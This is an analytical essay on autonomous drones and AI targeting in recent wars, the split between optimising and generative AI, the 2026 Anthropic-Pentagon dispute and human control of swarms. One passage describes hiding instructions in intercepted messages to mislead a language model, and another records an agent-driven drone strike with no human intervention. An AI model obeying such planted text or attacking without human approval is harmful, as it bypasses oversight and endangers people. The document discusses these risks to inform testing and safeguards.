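| Do I go ahead? | The launch | The crew | Anything that changes after take-off |

These people also know different things. The crew may have watched the area for hours but probably doesn't know which pictures trained the software. The engineers know that but may never have seen the area.

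The problem in the first row is an old one. In the 1980s the computer scientist David Parnas resigned from a panel advising on the Strategic Defense Initiative, an American plan to shoot down ballistic missiles automatically. Jon Lindsay retells his objections in *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*. Parnas pointed out that programmers must make assumptions about the enemy's weapons, and that the enemy can change some of them on the day of battle. Armed forces normally cope by repairing software in the field, and Parnas recalled programmers travelling to Navy ships by helicopter. A missile war lasting 30 to 90 minutes would leave no time for that. Drone makers have more time, since they can retrain a model between flights, but the software on a drone that has lost contact still relies on the assumptions made before takeoff.

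Nothing fully replaces a pilot's last look at the target, because a pilot can call off an attack for a reason nobody anticipated. Engineers can program a drone to break off when it detects an ambulance, but only if somebody thought of ambulances beforehand and trained the software to recognise them.

Gunners also decide before the impact, and they can't call a shell back. Antena 3's *„Vom trăi într-un film «Terminator». Nu e o glumă*, a Romanian account of the New York Times investigation in Zaporizhzhia, reports that some experts want to make AI compulsory in weapons because unguided bombs and shells can't detect what they will hit. But a shell usually lands within a minute or two, near coordinates that somebody chose, while an autonomous drone may fly for a quarter of an hour and then choose among several objects. The people who launched the drone know less about what it will hit, although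 it might well do less harm than the shell.

According to The Insider, people in the Zaporizhzhia strike picked the petrol station, made propane tanks a target category and launched the drone, which failed to get round a building beside the station and exploded there. Nobody appears to have chosen that building, and because the drone had no antenna, nobody could turn it away.

The people who sent it may still have learned what happened because, according to Antena 3, Russian forces often fly reconnaissance drones that can record strikes. They could use such a recording to change the settings for the next flight.

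### One attack, shared between people and software

People who say that these weapons blur the line between human and machine may mean that people and software share a decision, that machines do what soldiers used to do, that software filters what a soldier sees, or that pilots' footage trains the next model.

Swarmer's software, which coordinates small groups of Ukrainian bomber drones, splits attack decisions between the operator and the machine. *Autonomous Systems Wage War*, a newsletter article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, quotes a Ukrainian officer as saying of such swarms, "You set the target and they do the rest." According to the most detailed account, the operator orders a strike on a marked target, and the software determines when each drone attacks and whether another bomb is needed.

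Suppose an operator approves an attack on a trench, and the thirtieth bomb kills a medic who has just arrived. The operator did not approve that bomb individually. The software released it because it had not detected that the target was destroyed, and an engineer had written the rule for when to stop. An investigator with good records could identify what each contributed to the death, so it is fair to call the line between human and machine decisions blurred only if nobody kept those records.

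Human and machine share the decision even more when the tracking software switches from the truck a pilot marked to a similar one, which neither the pilot nor the software's designers meant to hit. The pilot's choice and the software's error both help explain the strike, and video from the drone may be the only way to tell them apart.

### Surrendering to a robot

In July 2025 Ukraine's 3rd Assault Brigade announced that Russian soldiers in the Kharkiv region had surrendered to its drones and ground robots. The brigade did not give a date for the operation, according to Kyiv Independent's *Ukrainian assault brigade captures Russian troops using only drones and robots* (2025), but *Autonomous Systems Wage War* places it in June and adds that the robot carried 138 pounds (about 63 kilograms) of explosives. Drones and explosive robots had already hit the position. As another robot approached,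 the soldiers in a wrecked dugout wrote on cardboard that they wanted to surrender. Ukrainian operators saw the sign through a drone and guided two survivors to Ukrainian lines with flying drones, according to Militarnyi's *Ukrainian Ground Drones Storm Russian Position, Take Prisoners in Battlefield First*. Euromaidan Press' *First battlefield capitulation to robots* reports that Ukrainian infantry came in only afterwards.

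The brigade called the Kharkiv operation a first, but the Lowy Institute's *Ukraine ground robots are increasingly going offensive* gives a later case as the likely first surrender to a remotely piloted ground vehicle. In January 2026, three Russian soldiers surrendered to a Ukrainian robot near Lyman. Its operators, working by remote control, guided the soldiers until Ukrainian forces took them into custody, according to the manufacturer's account in UNITED24 Media's *Ukrainian Drones Force Four Russian Soldiers to Surrender*. The claims may differ only because flying drones played such a large part in the Kharkiv operation.

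In a third case, near Huliaipole, the Russians heard a machine gun close by and surrendered without knowing that a robot carried it, according to a Ukrainian instructor with the call sign Mengel in Euromaidan Press' *Russians surrendered to Ukrainian robot without knowing it was robot* (2026).

In these cases, the robots took over dangerous work, such as approaching the enemy and threatening to fire. In the Kharkiv and Lyman cases, people watched by video and controlled the machines. People still mostly operate ground robots remotely, according to RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026). Any autonomy the robots have tends to cover narrow tasks, such as highlighting enemy positions. These events are also rare compared with the robots' ordinary work. 404 Media's *Ukraine Says Russians Are Surrendering to Robots* reports that President Zelenskyy claimed 22,000 ground-robot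 missions in three months, while the Lowy Institute cites a Ukrainian count of just over 100 Russian surrenders during the winter.

Headlines about surrender to a robot usually describe surrender to a person somewhere else. An autonomous weapon would have to recognise the surrender by itself. The law of war protects people who clearly show that they have stopped fighting, provided the other side can reasonably recognise it. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) sets out the objection that autonomous weapons would miss the subtle cues that distinguish an active fighter from one who is surrendering, wounded or unconscious. Sparrow's *Twenty seconds to comply* (2015) is an earlier paper on recognising surrender.

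Software would have difficulty with the cardboard sign because it would have to notice the sign, read it and work out which people it applied to. Engineers could train it on something simpler, such as raised hands, but an unconscious soldier can't raise them. A simple signal would also be easy to abuse. If holding up cardboard reliably stopped a drone, soldiers would do it whenever one came near, and the army that owned the drones would probably remove the rule.

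The developer Alexander Kokhanovskyy says ten drones killed Russian soldiers near Bakhmut. The drones reportedly sent back no video. If his account is right, nobody could have accepted a surrender, even if the soldiers had signalled it clearly.

### What a soldier sees

Software can also influence a decision that a person makes alone. The American company Anduril is developing two headsets that lay digital information over a soldier's view. One, part of a US$159 million Army programme called Soldier Borne Mission Command, attaches to existing helmets. The other, EagleEye, is a complete helmet that Anduril is developing with its own money.

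RBC-Ukraine's *Армія США тестує бойові AR-окуляри з підтримкою Gemini і Claude*, a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, describes how the AR glasses the US Army is testing are meant to work. The soldier sees a map, routes and the positions of nearby drones, while image-recognition software picks out threats such as enemy trucks and artillery. The soldier can give an order in ordinary speech, such as a request to evacuate a casualty, and a large language model turns it into commands for the machines.

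Anduril's founder, Palmer Luckey, calls the company's AI-powered EagleEye helmet "a new teammate" rather than a tool, as quoted in Mobility Engineering Technology's *Anduril Brings AI-Powered Display to New EagleEye Army Helmets*. Digital Watch's *The AI soldier and the ethics of war*, an opinion piece, takes the phrase as a sign that command is turning into collaboration, with soldiers "becoming both operators and operated". But Luckey was promoting a product, and in the design RBC-Ukraine describes, the soldier still gives the orders.

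The display can still change what a soldier decides by changing what he notices. If a headset found 70 percent of enemy vehicles, as Ukraine's software for reconnaissance video reportedly does, it would leave the rest unmarked. A soldier can reject a marked vehicle, but nothing prompts him to check a patch of trees that looks empty. He may also overlook civilians, because a headset trained only to mark enemy trucks will not mark a family sheltering behind one.

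A headset may also give soldiers too much information. RBC-Ukraine reports that former soldiers and RAND analysts worry a soldier will lose concentration while listening to the radio, reading graphics and watching his surroundings. Trials could measure this by comparing what soldiers miss with and without the headset.

The Army's 75th Ranger Regiment has recently tested Anduril's equipment, and the company plans to supply hundreds of improved prototypes for tests in early 2027, according to Defense Daily's *Anduril Details Upgraded Tech For SBMC Phase 2*. The Army may choose a supplier in 2028. No public report describes the headsets being used in combat, so any claim about their effect on soldiers' judgement is still a prediction.

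The chief executive of Rivet, another American company, imagines a soldier commanding an AI agent, which then commands the robots and drones (Terrill, 2026, *Startup wants US soldiers to command AI agents through its smart glasses*). If the soldier said "check the truck by the barn" and there were two trucks, the agent would have to decide which one he meant.

### What pilots' footage teaches

Human decisions can also affect what later machines learn. Ukraine gives companies battlefield video to train AI models, and some of it presumably comes from pilots who were only trying to hit something or stay alive. Where they pointed the camera determined which objects the models can learn from.

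Drone footage doesn't show why the pilot attacked. A pilot may have attacked a plain white van because a scout saw soldiers unloading shells from it. If somebody later labels the frame "military vehicle", a model trained on it learns from the van's appearance without the scout's report. Careful labelling can prevent this mistake, but only if the labeller knows the pilot's reasons. Models trained on footage from software-guided drones might even learn the software's own errors, if labellers take an attack as proof that the target was a proper one.

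In *AI Aids the Pretense of Military “Precision”*, an essay in Issues in Science and Technology, the anthropologist of technology Lucy Suchman writes that targeting systems need large, up-to-date collections of labelled "military objects". Armed forces do not publish the details that outsiders would need to judge whether the labels are valid. She cites a claim by Ukrainian technologists in October 2023 that drones could identify and attack 64 types of Russian military object without an operator. People would still have to decide what belongs in each type. CSIS found no such autonomy at the front up to the end of 2024, so the claim may describe what the software could do rather than how units used it.

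Some autonomous weapons don't learn from pilots. A Ukrainian expert said the Zaporizhzhia drone was trained in virtual reality, so its makers could have taught it to recognize a propane tank without any combat footage.

Collecting data at the front also mixes development with use. In *Myth, Power, and Agency* (Csernatoni, Broeders and colleagues, 2025), Marijn Hoijtink argues that armies increasingly treat war as a laboratory, where a failure counts as a lesson for the next version. She warns that this speeds risky technology into the field. Russia's flights over Zaporizhzhia fit her description, since Ukrainian officials call them tests.

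### Has the boundary dissolved?

Ingvild Bode, another contributor to the same collection, argues that the capacity to act now arises from how people and machines work together and no longer belongs to the person alone. She calls this "distributed agency". In her account, software takes over part of the thinking. It lets people use far more data than they could read, but leaves out context they would need to understand what they see, and so changes what they choose. Bode therefore rejects the usual picture of a person controlling a machine, which assumes that influence runs only from the person to the machine.

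Andrew Hoskins, a professor at the University of Edinburgh, calls the human in the loop "a nonsensical argument" in UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* He says the operator is nearly always under pressure to defer to the machine (a form of automation bias).

One could object that people are involved at every stage. The Zaporizhzhia drone looked for propane tanks because its developers had included them, and it flew where it did because planners had entered that destination. Ukrainian officials say that Russia also aimed its test drones in the city at military recruitment centres, so people were apparently choosing among different kinds of targets. When Ukraine tested its own system in Crimea, the drones targeted fuel depots and military equipment, according to its former defence minister. On this view, the software has limits only because people set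 them, and the line blurs because one decision is spread across many people.

Lindsay's history of computing supports this reply. He argues that new information technology has mostly created more work for people instead of simply replacing them, because somebody has to design, supply and repair it. Ukraine's drones need people to label video, load maps and retrain models. Suchman criticizes these systems, but her essay also supports the reply because she objects to the human assumptions hidden inside them.

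The reply is persuasive against the idea that machines now decide instead of people. It answers Bode less well, since Bode never claims that people have stopped deciding. An operator may have set every limit personally and still choose badly because the software marked one vehicle and missed another. But scouts, maps and radio reports have always influenced soldiers' choices in this way, and nobody thinks a misleading map is a decision-maker. Software influences choices faster, and its errors are harder to question than a scout's.

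The reply is also weaker for swarms. If two drones lose contact and both attack the same vehicle, nobody chose that outcome, even though people wrote every rule. If a weapon changed its own program in flight, its actions would be even harder to trace to a person. There is no public evidence of either in combat so far, so for the weapons now in use the blur is mainly organisational.

In practice the two sides want similar things. Bode still wants people to decide on the use of force, and asks armies to specify what role the person in the loop has. Someone whose job is to take responsibility needs the authority, information and time to do it. This is also a demand about organisation, and it applies to the engineer who sets a confidence score as much as to the soldier who presses the button.

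### Does speed force people out?

Another argument is that people could keep these decisions but won't. On this view, an army that waits for human approval will lose to an enemy whose machines can find and attack a target in seconds. Each side then removes the person because it expects the other to, even if both would rather not. Hoskins accepts a broader version of this argument. "When facing an existential threat, you will use whatever means possible," he told UNITED24 Media.

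Speed is a strong reason to automate defence against fast weapons. A missile that flies at 300 metres a second and comes into view 6 kilometres away arrives in 20 seconds. A crew that takes 10 seconds to approve an interception has used half that time. Lindsay recounts that speed was also the justification for automating the Strategic Defense Initiative. An automated defence could still mistake an airliner for a missile and kill hundreds of people. But an incoming missile has nobody on board, and its speed and course help to identify it.

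Drones are slower, and one that flies at 50 metres a second and is detected at 10 kilometres leaves 200 seconds, which is plenty for a person to approve one interception. If 40 such drones arrive together, a single operator has five seconds for each. The time pressure then comes from the number of drones, and an army can relieve it by adding operators as well as automation. A person can stay involved, as with the Ukrainian interceptor drone whose operator orders each attack. UNITED24 Media reports a success rate of up to 95 percent for AI-assisted interceptors, though that is evidently a best case.

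Most of the attacks in this war could wait for a person's approval. An FPV drone covering 10 kilometres at 20 metres a second flies for more than eight minutes, so a ten-second check adds about 2 percent to that time. Fixed targets, such as petrol stations, leave even more time for a check. Some targets move quickly, such as a rocket launcher that fires and drives away. Even then, finding the launcher and flying to it may take most of the time, and software can speed up the search while a person still approves the attack.

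Soldiers' purchases also suggest that lost links matter more to them than slow pilots. Both armies fly fibre-optic drones, which protect against jamming but don't let a pilot react any faster than a radio link does. Swarmer's operator can transmit only once a minute, a delay that would make no sense if every second counted. RAND likewise attributes the appeal of autonomy for ground robots to radio links that fail and cables that break.

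Pilots also have reason to want autonomy for their own safety. Antena 3 reports that they have become prime targets, and a drone that needs no pilot puts none at risk.

This evidence comes from one war with heavy jamming. American planners expect faster wars and give speed as a reason for full autonomy. They might be right about a battle between two large swarms, but only if the machines fight each other directly. Attack drones in Ukraine mostly hit vehicles, trenches and buildings. A Russian drone that selects a propane tank as its target without human input doesn't reduce the time a Ukrainian pilot has to examine a truck. Because the drone works under jamming, Ukraine might still copy it, but Ukraine could do so without shortening any decision that a person still has time to make.

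An army can often deal with a lost link and still have a person pick the target. The pilot can control the drone through a fibre-optic cable, or lock on to the target before the drone enters the jammed zone. For a fixed target such as a fuel depot, planners can choose the exact object from photographs before launch. None of these methods works for a vehicle that keeps moving beyond the reach of any link. To hit such vehicles with drones, an army has to let software choose among them.

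## Is "optimising" AI different in kind from generative AI?

The software that picks targets for a cheap drone is far simpler than a chatbot, and some people find that reassuring. They distinguish generative AI, which produces new text, images, code or plans, from AI that recognises objects, makes predictions or looks for the best option under a fixed measure, such as the shortest route. If the two differ in kind, chatbots' tendency to make things up is no reason to distrust the software on a drone.

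"Optimising AI" is an unofficial name for the first kind. Engineers more often speak of predictive AI, discriminative AI (because it distinguishes between categories) or narrow AI (because each system does one job). These terms overlap but don't mean quite the same thing. A route planner, for example, is narrow but doesn't classify anything.

### The case for a difference

A drone's classifier can only choose from a fixed list of categories. It can't add a category, write a persuasive argument for an attack or take up some other task. Engineers can test it on thousands of labelled pictures and count its mistakes. A program that assigns tasks to drones is even easier to check, because anyone can redo the arithmetic. A generative model might write almost anything, including falsehoods stated as fact, and tests can cover only a tiny share of what it could write.

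In an NPR interview, Yaroslav Azhnyuk of The Fourth Law likened his company's guided drones to calculators. He contrasted them with Claude, a large language model made by the American company Anthropic, and even with the AI that steers a Tesla. He considers his drones no more likely to rise up than "a warehouse with artillery shells", and he is surely right. But he also said that such simple image recognition makes it possible to choose a target autonomously, so a drone that is incapable of rebellion could still attack something that nobody picked.

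Developments Today's *AI in the Kill Chain* calls generative AI "different in kind" from the image recognition in Project Maven, the Pentagon's best-known targeting programme. The article rewrites a March 2026 MIT Technology Review report that relied on an unnamed defence official. It describes Maven's work as "well-defined, supervised tasks", and generative AI as more flexible but less tested in battle, less transparent and more prone to confident mistakes. It is unclear whether the official or the journalist drew this contrast. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, a commentary from the British think tank RUSI, also treats the distinction between predictive and generative models as important, and warns that generative models may have a poor grasp of military policy.

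Wood and colleagues argue more generally that a criticism of one type of military AI often doesn't apply to another, and they would like people to name the particular system they mean instead of saying "AI". Distinguishing optimising AI from generative AI is a small step in that direction.

### Inputs, outputs, training and testing

"Optimising" AI includes programs that have little in common, such as classifiers, which learn from examples, and programs that assign tasks, which may not learn anything.

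| | Image classifier | Task-assignment program | Large language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | A picture | A list of tasks, scores and limits | Text, and often pictures |
| Output | A category and a confidence score | A plan | New text, one piece at a time |
| Training | Labelled pictures | Usually none | Huge amounts of text, then examples and ratings of good answers |
| Testing | Count mistakes on new labelled pictures | Compare its plans with the best possible ones | Judge its answers to many sample requests |

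The biggest difference is in the outputs. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or parts of words) has about 10^470 possible answers that are 100 tokens long. Nearly all of them are nonsense, but nobody could list the sensible ones in advance, let alone check them.

Testers also need a different way to recognise a mistake. A picture of a tank has a correct label, but if an officer asks which of 20 targets matters most, experts may disagree, so somebody has to define a good answer before anyone can count bad ones. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), a ruling in a lawsuit between Anthropic and the Pentagon, describes how cloud companies and the Pentagon test each new Claude model before the military uses it. They give it requests that imitate real tasks and compare its answers with people's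 answers and with set baselines. Such a test can be rigorous, but it measures performance only on the kinds of request that the testers thought to include.

Language models also usually choose each token partly at random, so the same question can get different answers. Engineers can switch off this randomness, though a small change in wording may still change the answer.

The court order records as undisputed that a deployed Claude model cannot change on its own, and that Anthropic has to train a new model to replace it. In this respect Claude is like the classifier on a drone, although people sometimes wrongly imagine that a generative model keeps changing as they use it.

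### Where the line breaks down

Generative models are also products of optimisation. When engineers train a classifier, they commonly measure each error like this:

loss = −ln(p)

Here p is the probability the software gave the correct label. If that probability was 90 percent, the loss is about 0.1, and if it was 10 percent, the loss is about 2.3. Training adjusts the network to make the average loss as small as possible. Engineers train a language model with the same formula, except that p is the probability the model gave the token that came next in the text. A language model is therefore much like a classifier with tens of thousands of categories. It runs repeatedly, and each token it chooses becomes part of its next input.

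Wood and colleagues quote a leading textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, which defines AI as the study of agents that "do the right thing", where people supply the objective that determines what is right. On that definition, all AI is optimising AI. Wood and colleagues find it too broad because it would also cover a toaster, which does the right thing when it toasts bread.

The contrast between recognising and inventing is also weaker than it sounds. A simple classifier must divide 100 percent among its categories. If those are car, truck and tank, and it is shown a combine harvester for the first time, it might output "tank, 80 percent", because engineers gave it no "none of these" option. It has in effect invented a tank, much as a language model might write a fluent paragraph about a military unit missing from its training text. The classifier's mistakes are easier to plan for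 because there are only a few wrong labels. The language model can add a plausible reason to its mistake, which may make an officer less likely to check.

An optimiser that makes no mistakes can still do harm if somebody gave it the wrong measure to optimise. The assignment program that sent a drone at a vehicle with civilians beside it had calculated correctly. A whole headquarters can also do harm by working correctly towards the wrong measure.

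Suppose a headquarters uses software to plan its staff's time, and sets it to maximise the number of possible targets they get through in ten hours. Five percent of the entries on the target list are wrong. A 30-minute check catches nine wrong entries in ten, and a three-minute check catches half. With the long check, the staff get through 20 entries and can expect 0.1 wrong strikes. With the short check, they get through 200 and can expect five. The software will recommend the short check, and would score perfectly on a test of how well it met its objective, even though the short check leads to 50 times as many wrong strikes for ten times the output.

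### A language model that ranks targets

Project Maven began in 2017 as an attempt to apply image recognition to the Pentagon's drone video. Google worked on it until its employees protested in 2018. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which interprets satellite images, took over supervision in 2022, according to The Nation (2026). The software, now called the Maven Smart System, comes from the American company Palantir and shows intelligence from many sources on a single map.

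Maven now does much more than classify images. RUSI lists tools that track objects, compare plans, match weapons to targets, estimate harm to civilians and assess the results of a strike. Claude reportedly ran inside the same system during the American attacks on Iran in 2026. Wood and colleagues describe a similar mixture in another Palantir product, MetaConstellation, in which image models find vehicles, language software reads intercepted messages, and users type questions in plain English. The distinction between optimising and generative AI applies to the parts of such a system, but not to the whole.

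In Developments Today's retelling of the official's account, someone gives a generative model a list of possible targets and asks it to rank them, considering factors such as where aircraft are. People then check the ranking and are responsible for how they use it. Developments Today presents this as current practice, while MIT Technology Review described only how the military might use such a model.

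An optimiser ranks options. Scaleout's drone software does this with a weighted formula, so an engineer can recalculate any score and see why one vehicle came first. A language model can also rank options and give its reasons, but those may not be what produced the ranking. Testers can still learn a lot by shuffling the list or changing an irrelevant detail, such as a file number, and asking again. If the order of the targets changes, the ranking depends on something it shouldn't. The model is still generative, but an ordinary program can stop it from adding targets by rejecting any answer that includes one missing from the original list.

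These checks can't find a mistake in the list itself. RUSI reports that an American strike on a school in Minab killed nearly 200 civilians during the Iran campaign, and attributes the strike to outdated data and therefore to human error. Citing the Pentagon's preliminary investigation, Defense One (2026) reports that the building had once belonged to the military base next door and was fenced off between 2013 and 2016, a change the Defense Intelligence Agency apparently missed. Defense One argues that Maven also let staff produce targets faster than they could verify them.

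The two explanations fit together, since an old record does more damage when nobody has time to question it. RUSI thinks AI tools were almost certainly involved in some of the work on this target, but there is no public evidence that a language model ranked it. Whether one did might have made no difference, because the school would still have been on the list even if a classifier had recognised the building correctly and a formula or a chatbot had ranked it sensibly as part of a base.

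The speed of the campaign is well documented, but its effect on how targets were checked is harder to establish. RUSI cites claims that the United States struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds on average. That average doesn't show how long each check took, because many teams work at once and planners may have prepared much of the list long before. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) reports that an American army corps used Maven to do with 20 people what had taken 2,000 in 2003. It also quotes Admiral Brad Cooper's assurance that humans will always make the final decisions on what to shoot.

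Even if that assurance is true, each person may have very little time per target. Whether they check targets as carefully as before depends on what work the software replaced. The remaining 20 people might do so if the missing 1,980 mostly copied coordinates between computers, but the army has lost a safeguard if some of them were analysts who used to notice that a building had become a school. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, considers the models so inaccurate that she calls speed "a cover for indiscriminate targeting". Testing her claim would require error rates for the models in use, which armed forces rarely publish.

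### A language model that passes on orders

In January 2026 the Pentagon opened a US$100 million prize contest for software that can turn a commander's speech, text or touch into action by a group of machines, according to Defense Innovation Unit's *DIU and DAWG Launch Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Prize Challenge* (2026). The machines include aircraft, ground vehicles and boats, and at present each one may need its own trained operator. Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm ‘orchestrator’* (2026) reports that the Pentagon wants any member of the armed forces to be able to command them in plain English.

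Google submitted a successful entry to the Pentagon's drone swarm contest but withdrew on 11 February after an internal ethics review, according to Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026). Several people familiar with the contest told Bloomberg that it would be critical to limit generative AI to translation and keep people in the loop (DroneDJ, 2026).

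Under that plan, the language model turns a sentence into a structured order, and conventional software carries it out. Suppose an officer says, "Hit the artillery in the wood east of the road, but stay away from the farm." The model has to produce an area, a target category and a forbidden zone. It might mark the wrong wood or leave out the farm. The software that assigns the drones would then carry out the faulty order, because it never receives the original sentence and can't check the order against it.

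This kind of mistake is fairly easy to catch. The system can draw the order on a map and wait for the officer to confirm it, and a simple program can refuse any order that has no boundary or time limit. If the model gets one order in 100 wrong and a unit gives 50 orders a day, the model makes a mistake every two days on average. If officers catch nine in ten of these mistakes on the map, one gets through every 20 days. They will probably catch fewer once they are used to the map being right.

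Limiting the language model to translation works only if the order already specifies what to attack. An officer under fire might say, "Deal with whatever is shooting at us." If the model then determines which vehicles that includes, it has made a targeting decision, regardless of the wording of the contract. The system could instead prompt the officer to choose from the objects the drones have found, which would add a few seconds.

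### An agent that carries out an attack

The American company Scout AI has gone beyond translation by demonstrating an AI agent, a program in which a model plans its own steps and uses other software or machines to carry them out. According to TechSpot, someone entered a command into a system called Fury Orchestrator. A model with more than 100 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) made a plan and passed parts of it to models about a tenth that size, which ran on a ground vehicle and several drones. Each smaller model sent its own commands to the software controlling its machine. The ground vehicle drove to a set point and released the drones. One of them flew to an unarmed truck and detonated an explosive charge on impact, with no human intervention during the attack.

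In a press release about what seems to be the same event, Scout AI (2026) says that it used real hardware in central California, with no scripted control or manual operation. That makes the event useful proof that the parts can work together. But a single success gives little idea of how reliable they are, and no opponent was trying to protect the truck by deceiving the system.

Whether the drone counts as an autonomous weapon depends on whether the command specified that particular truck or only a kind of truck. The size of the models makes no difference.

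The difference matters for testing. A drone that only steers towards a marked truck has one job, while an agent may take a different route to its goal each time. Its mistakes can also compound. An agent that gets each step right 98 percent of the time will complete a ten-step plan without a mistake only about 82 percent of the time. The real figure might be better, because an agent that notices a mistake can sometimes correct it. But it might also respond to a blocked road or a missing truck by doing something that nobody tested.

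Most of the remaining difference between optimising and generative AI disappears when a generative model is used as an agent. A false sentence in a report does no harm until somebody acts on it, but an agent acts on its own output. In Scout AI's system, a generative model produced the plan and commanded the software that did the flying. An investigation into a mistaken attack would have to examine both the model and the software.

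### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 Anthropic and the Pentagon fought over whether a company may forbid the military to use its language model in fully autonomous weapons. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The terms under which the Pentagon used Claude ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept these two.

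In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, gave two reasons for the limit on weapons: the most advanced AI systems are "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons", and without proper oversight such weapons can't be relied on to show the judgement of trained soldiers. He did not object to the partly autonomous weapons used in Ukraine, which he called vital, and he accepted that fully autonomous ones might one day prove critical for defence. He said the Pentagon turned down an offer to work together on reliability.

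His first reason applies to large general models but would not count against a small classifier that had passed its tests. His second reason applies to any software that attacks without a person involved.

The Pentagon objected above all to a supplier setting the limits. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company for permission to make an exception, which no army would want to do in the middle of a battle. Fortune (2026) reports that Michael also worried that a rogue developer could "poison the model". Thayer (2026) defends the Pentagon on similar grounds in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*. He accepts that a company may criticise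 the government and refuse its business, but thinks commanders can't be sure what they can rely on if a company reserves control over lawful military uses.

Michael's best example was Golden Dome, a planned American missile defence system partly based in space. He told Pirate Wires that there might be only 90 seconds to shoot down a missile, and that AI could tell a warhead from a decoy and help choose a weapon. This strongly supports automation but gives little reason to use Claude, since recognising a warhead is a classification problem and choosing a weapon is an optimisation problem. Michael said that Anthropic had been open to this use anyway.

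In public, the two sides had similar aims. Sean Parnell, a Pentagon spokesman, said that the department did not want to use AI to develop autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement", according to WFMD. SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic* reports that Michael described procedures that would allow more or less autonomy depending on the risk. But the Pentagon refused to write such a limit into the contract, and Anthropic was unwilling to rely on it to observe one voluntarily.

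On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the Pentagon up to six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced that Anthropic was a "supply chain risk", a label meant for suppliers who might sabotage military systems, and barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. The formal letter that followed was narrower. Amodei (2026), in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, read it as covering only the use of Claude in Pentagon contracts. OpenAI announced its own agreement for classified work on 28 February, and xAI reached a similar one. The military kept using Claude in the war against Iran.

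Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. On 27 August the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism. The court found it undisputed that Anthropic cannot access, alter or switch off a model once the military has it. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model.

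On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the label under the other law by two votes to one, finding "ample support" for it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). According to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a critical account by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the main difference is that the appeals court thought it enough that Anthropic trains the model and could in theory supply updates, and held that this law requires no finding of malice. The court also concluded that the Pentagon had acted because contract talks failed, not because of anything Anthropic said in public.

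On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed similar rulings before (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). On 20 November, Michael told CNBC that Anthropic was still a supply chain risk and that the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities" (Freedom Bunker, 2026, *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk*).

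Neither ruling settles whether a language model is reliable enough to choose targets. A win for Anthropic would not put a person in the loop either. Anthropic's limits exist only in a contract, and the company can't see what the military asks Claude to do or stop a use that breaks the terms, so military staff would have to enforce them.

### Choosing tests and safeguards

The distinction is most useful to the people who test these systems. They need to know how many false alarms a classifier gives in a realistic mixture of military and civilian objects. When they test a program that assigns tasks, they should look hardest at the measure it uses to score plans, and try cases in which the highest-scoring plan is one that no commander would accept.

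A language model needs to be tested with repeated and reworded requests, and with hostile text. An enemy who suspects that a model reads intercepted messages could hide instructions in them, much as armies use inflatable tanks to fool cameras. For an agent, the best safeguard may be to limit what it can operate. If the agent can plan a route but only a separate switch can arm the charge, a bad plan can't cause an explosion until somebody uses the switch.

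You can't tell whether people control a weapon from the kind of AI it contains. The Russian drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia apparently relied on image recognition, and nobody could call it back. An officer who gives a spoken order through a language model, checks it on a map and approves each target has far more control, even though the software is more complicated and more likely to misinterpret its input. A ban on generative AI in weapons would prohibit the officer's system but still allow the drone.

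## Can one person keep control of a swarm?

One person has directed about a hundred robots in a military exercise, but directing robots is easier than judging their attacks. A commander can send 20 drones to search a street with a single order, but must then judge separately whether each thing they find is a lawful target.

Even so, armies want small crews to control large swarms. *GURU* (2026), a paper on supervising complex automated systems, reports that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, treats at least one operator per aircraft as normal for military drones.

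The opposing demand is for "meaningful human control", which means that people should have enough knowledge, time and power to make the real decisions about an attack. The phrase has no agreed definition, but *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) draws on two earlier reviews to list four elements that most definitions share: trained operators who get clear information, a way to intervene and enough time to use it, a well-tested and predictable system, and a way to hold people to account.

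### Five conditions

These elements are easier to check if knowledge of the weapon, knowledge of the situation, and time are separate conditions, which makes five conditions in total. The table applies them to a piloted FPV drone, an FPV drone with terminal guidance, and a swarm that has no radio link and picks its own targets.

| Condition | Piloted drone | Drone with terminal guidance | Swarm without a radio link |
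|---|---|---|---|
| Does the operator know what the weapon will do? | Yes, it follows the controls | Mostly, though it may switch to a similar object | Only roughly, within the limits set before launch |
| Does the operator know the situation at the target? | Yes, if the video is good | Until lock-on, and later if the link holds | Only as it was before launch |
| Is there time to judge? | Usually minutes, but only seconds at the end | Yes, before lock-on | Yes, before launch, but with older information |
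| Can somebody intervene? | While the link works | While the link works | No |
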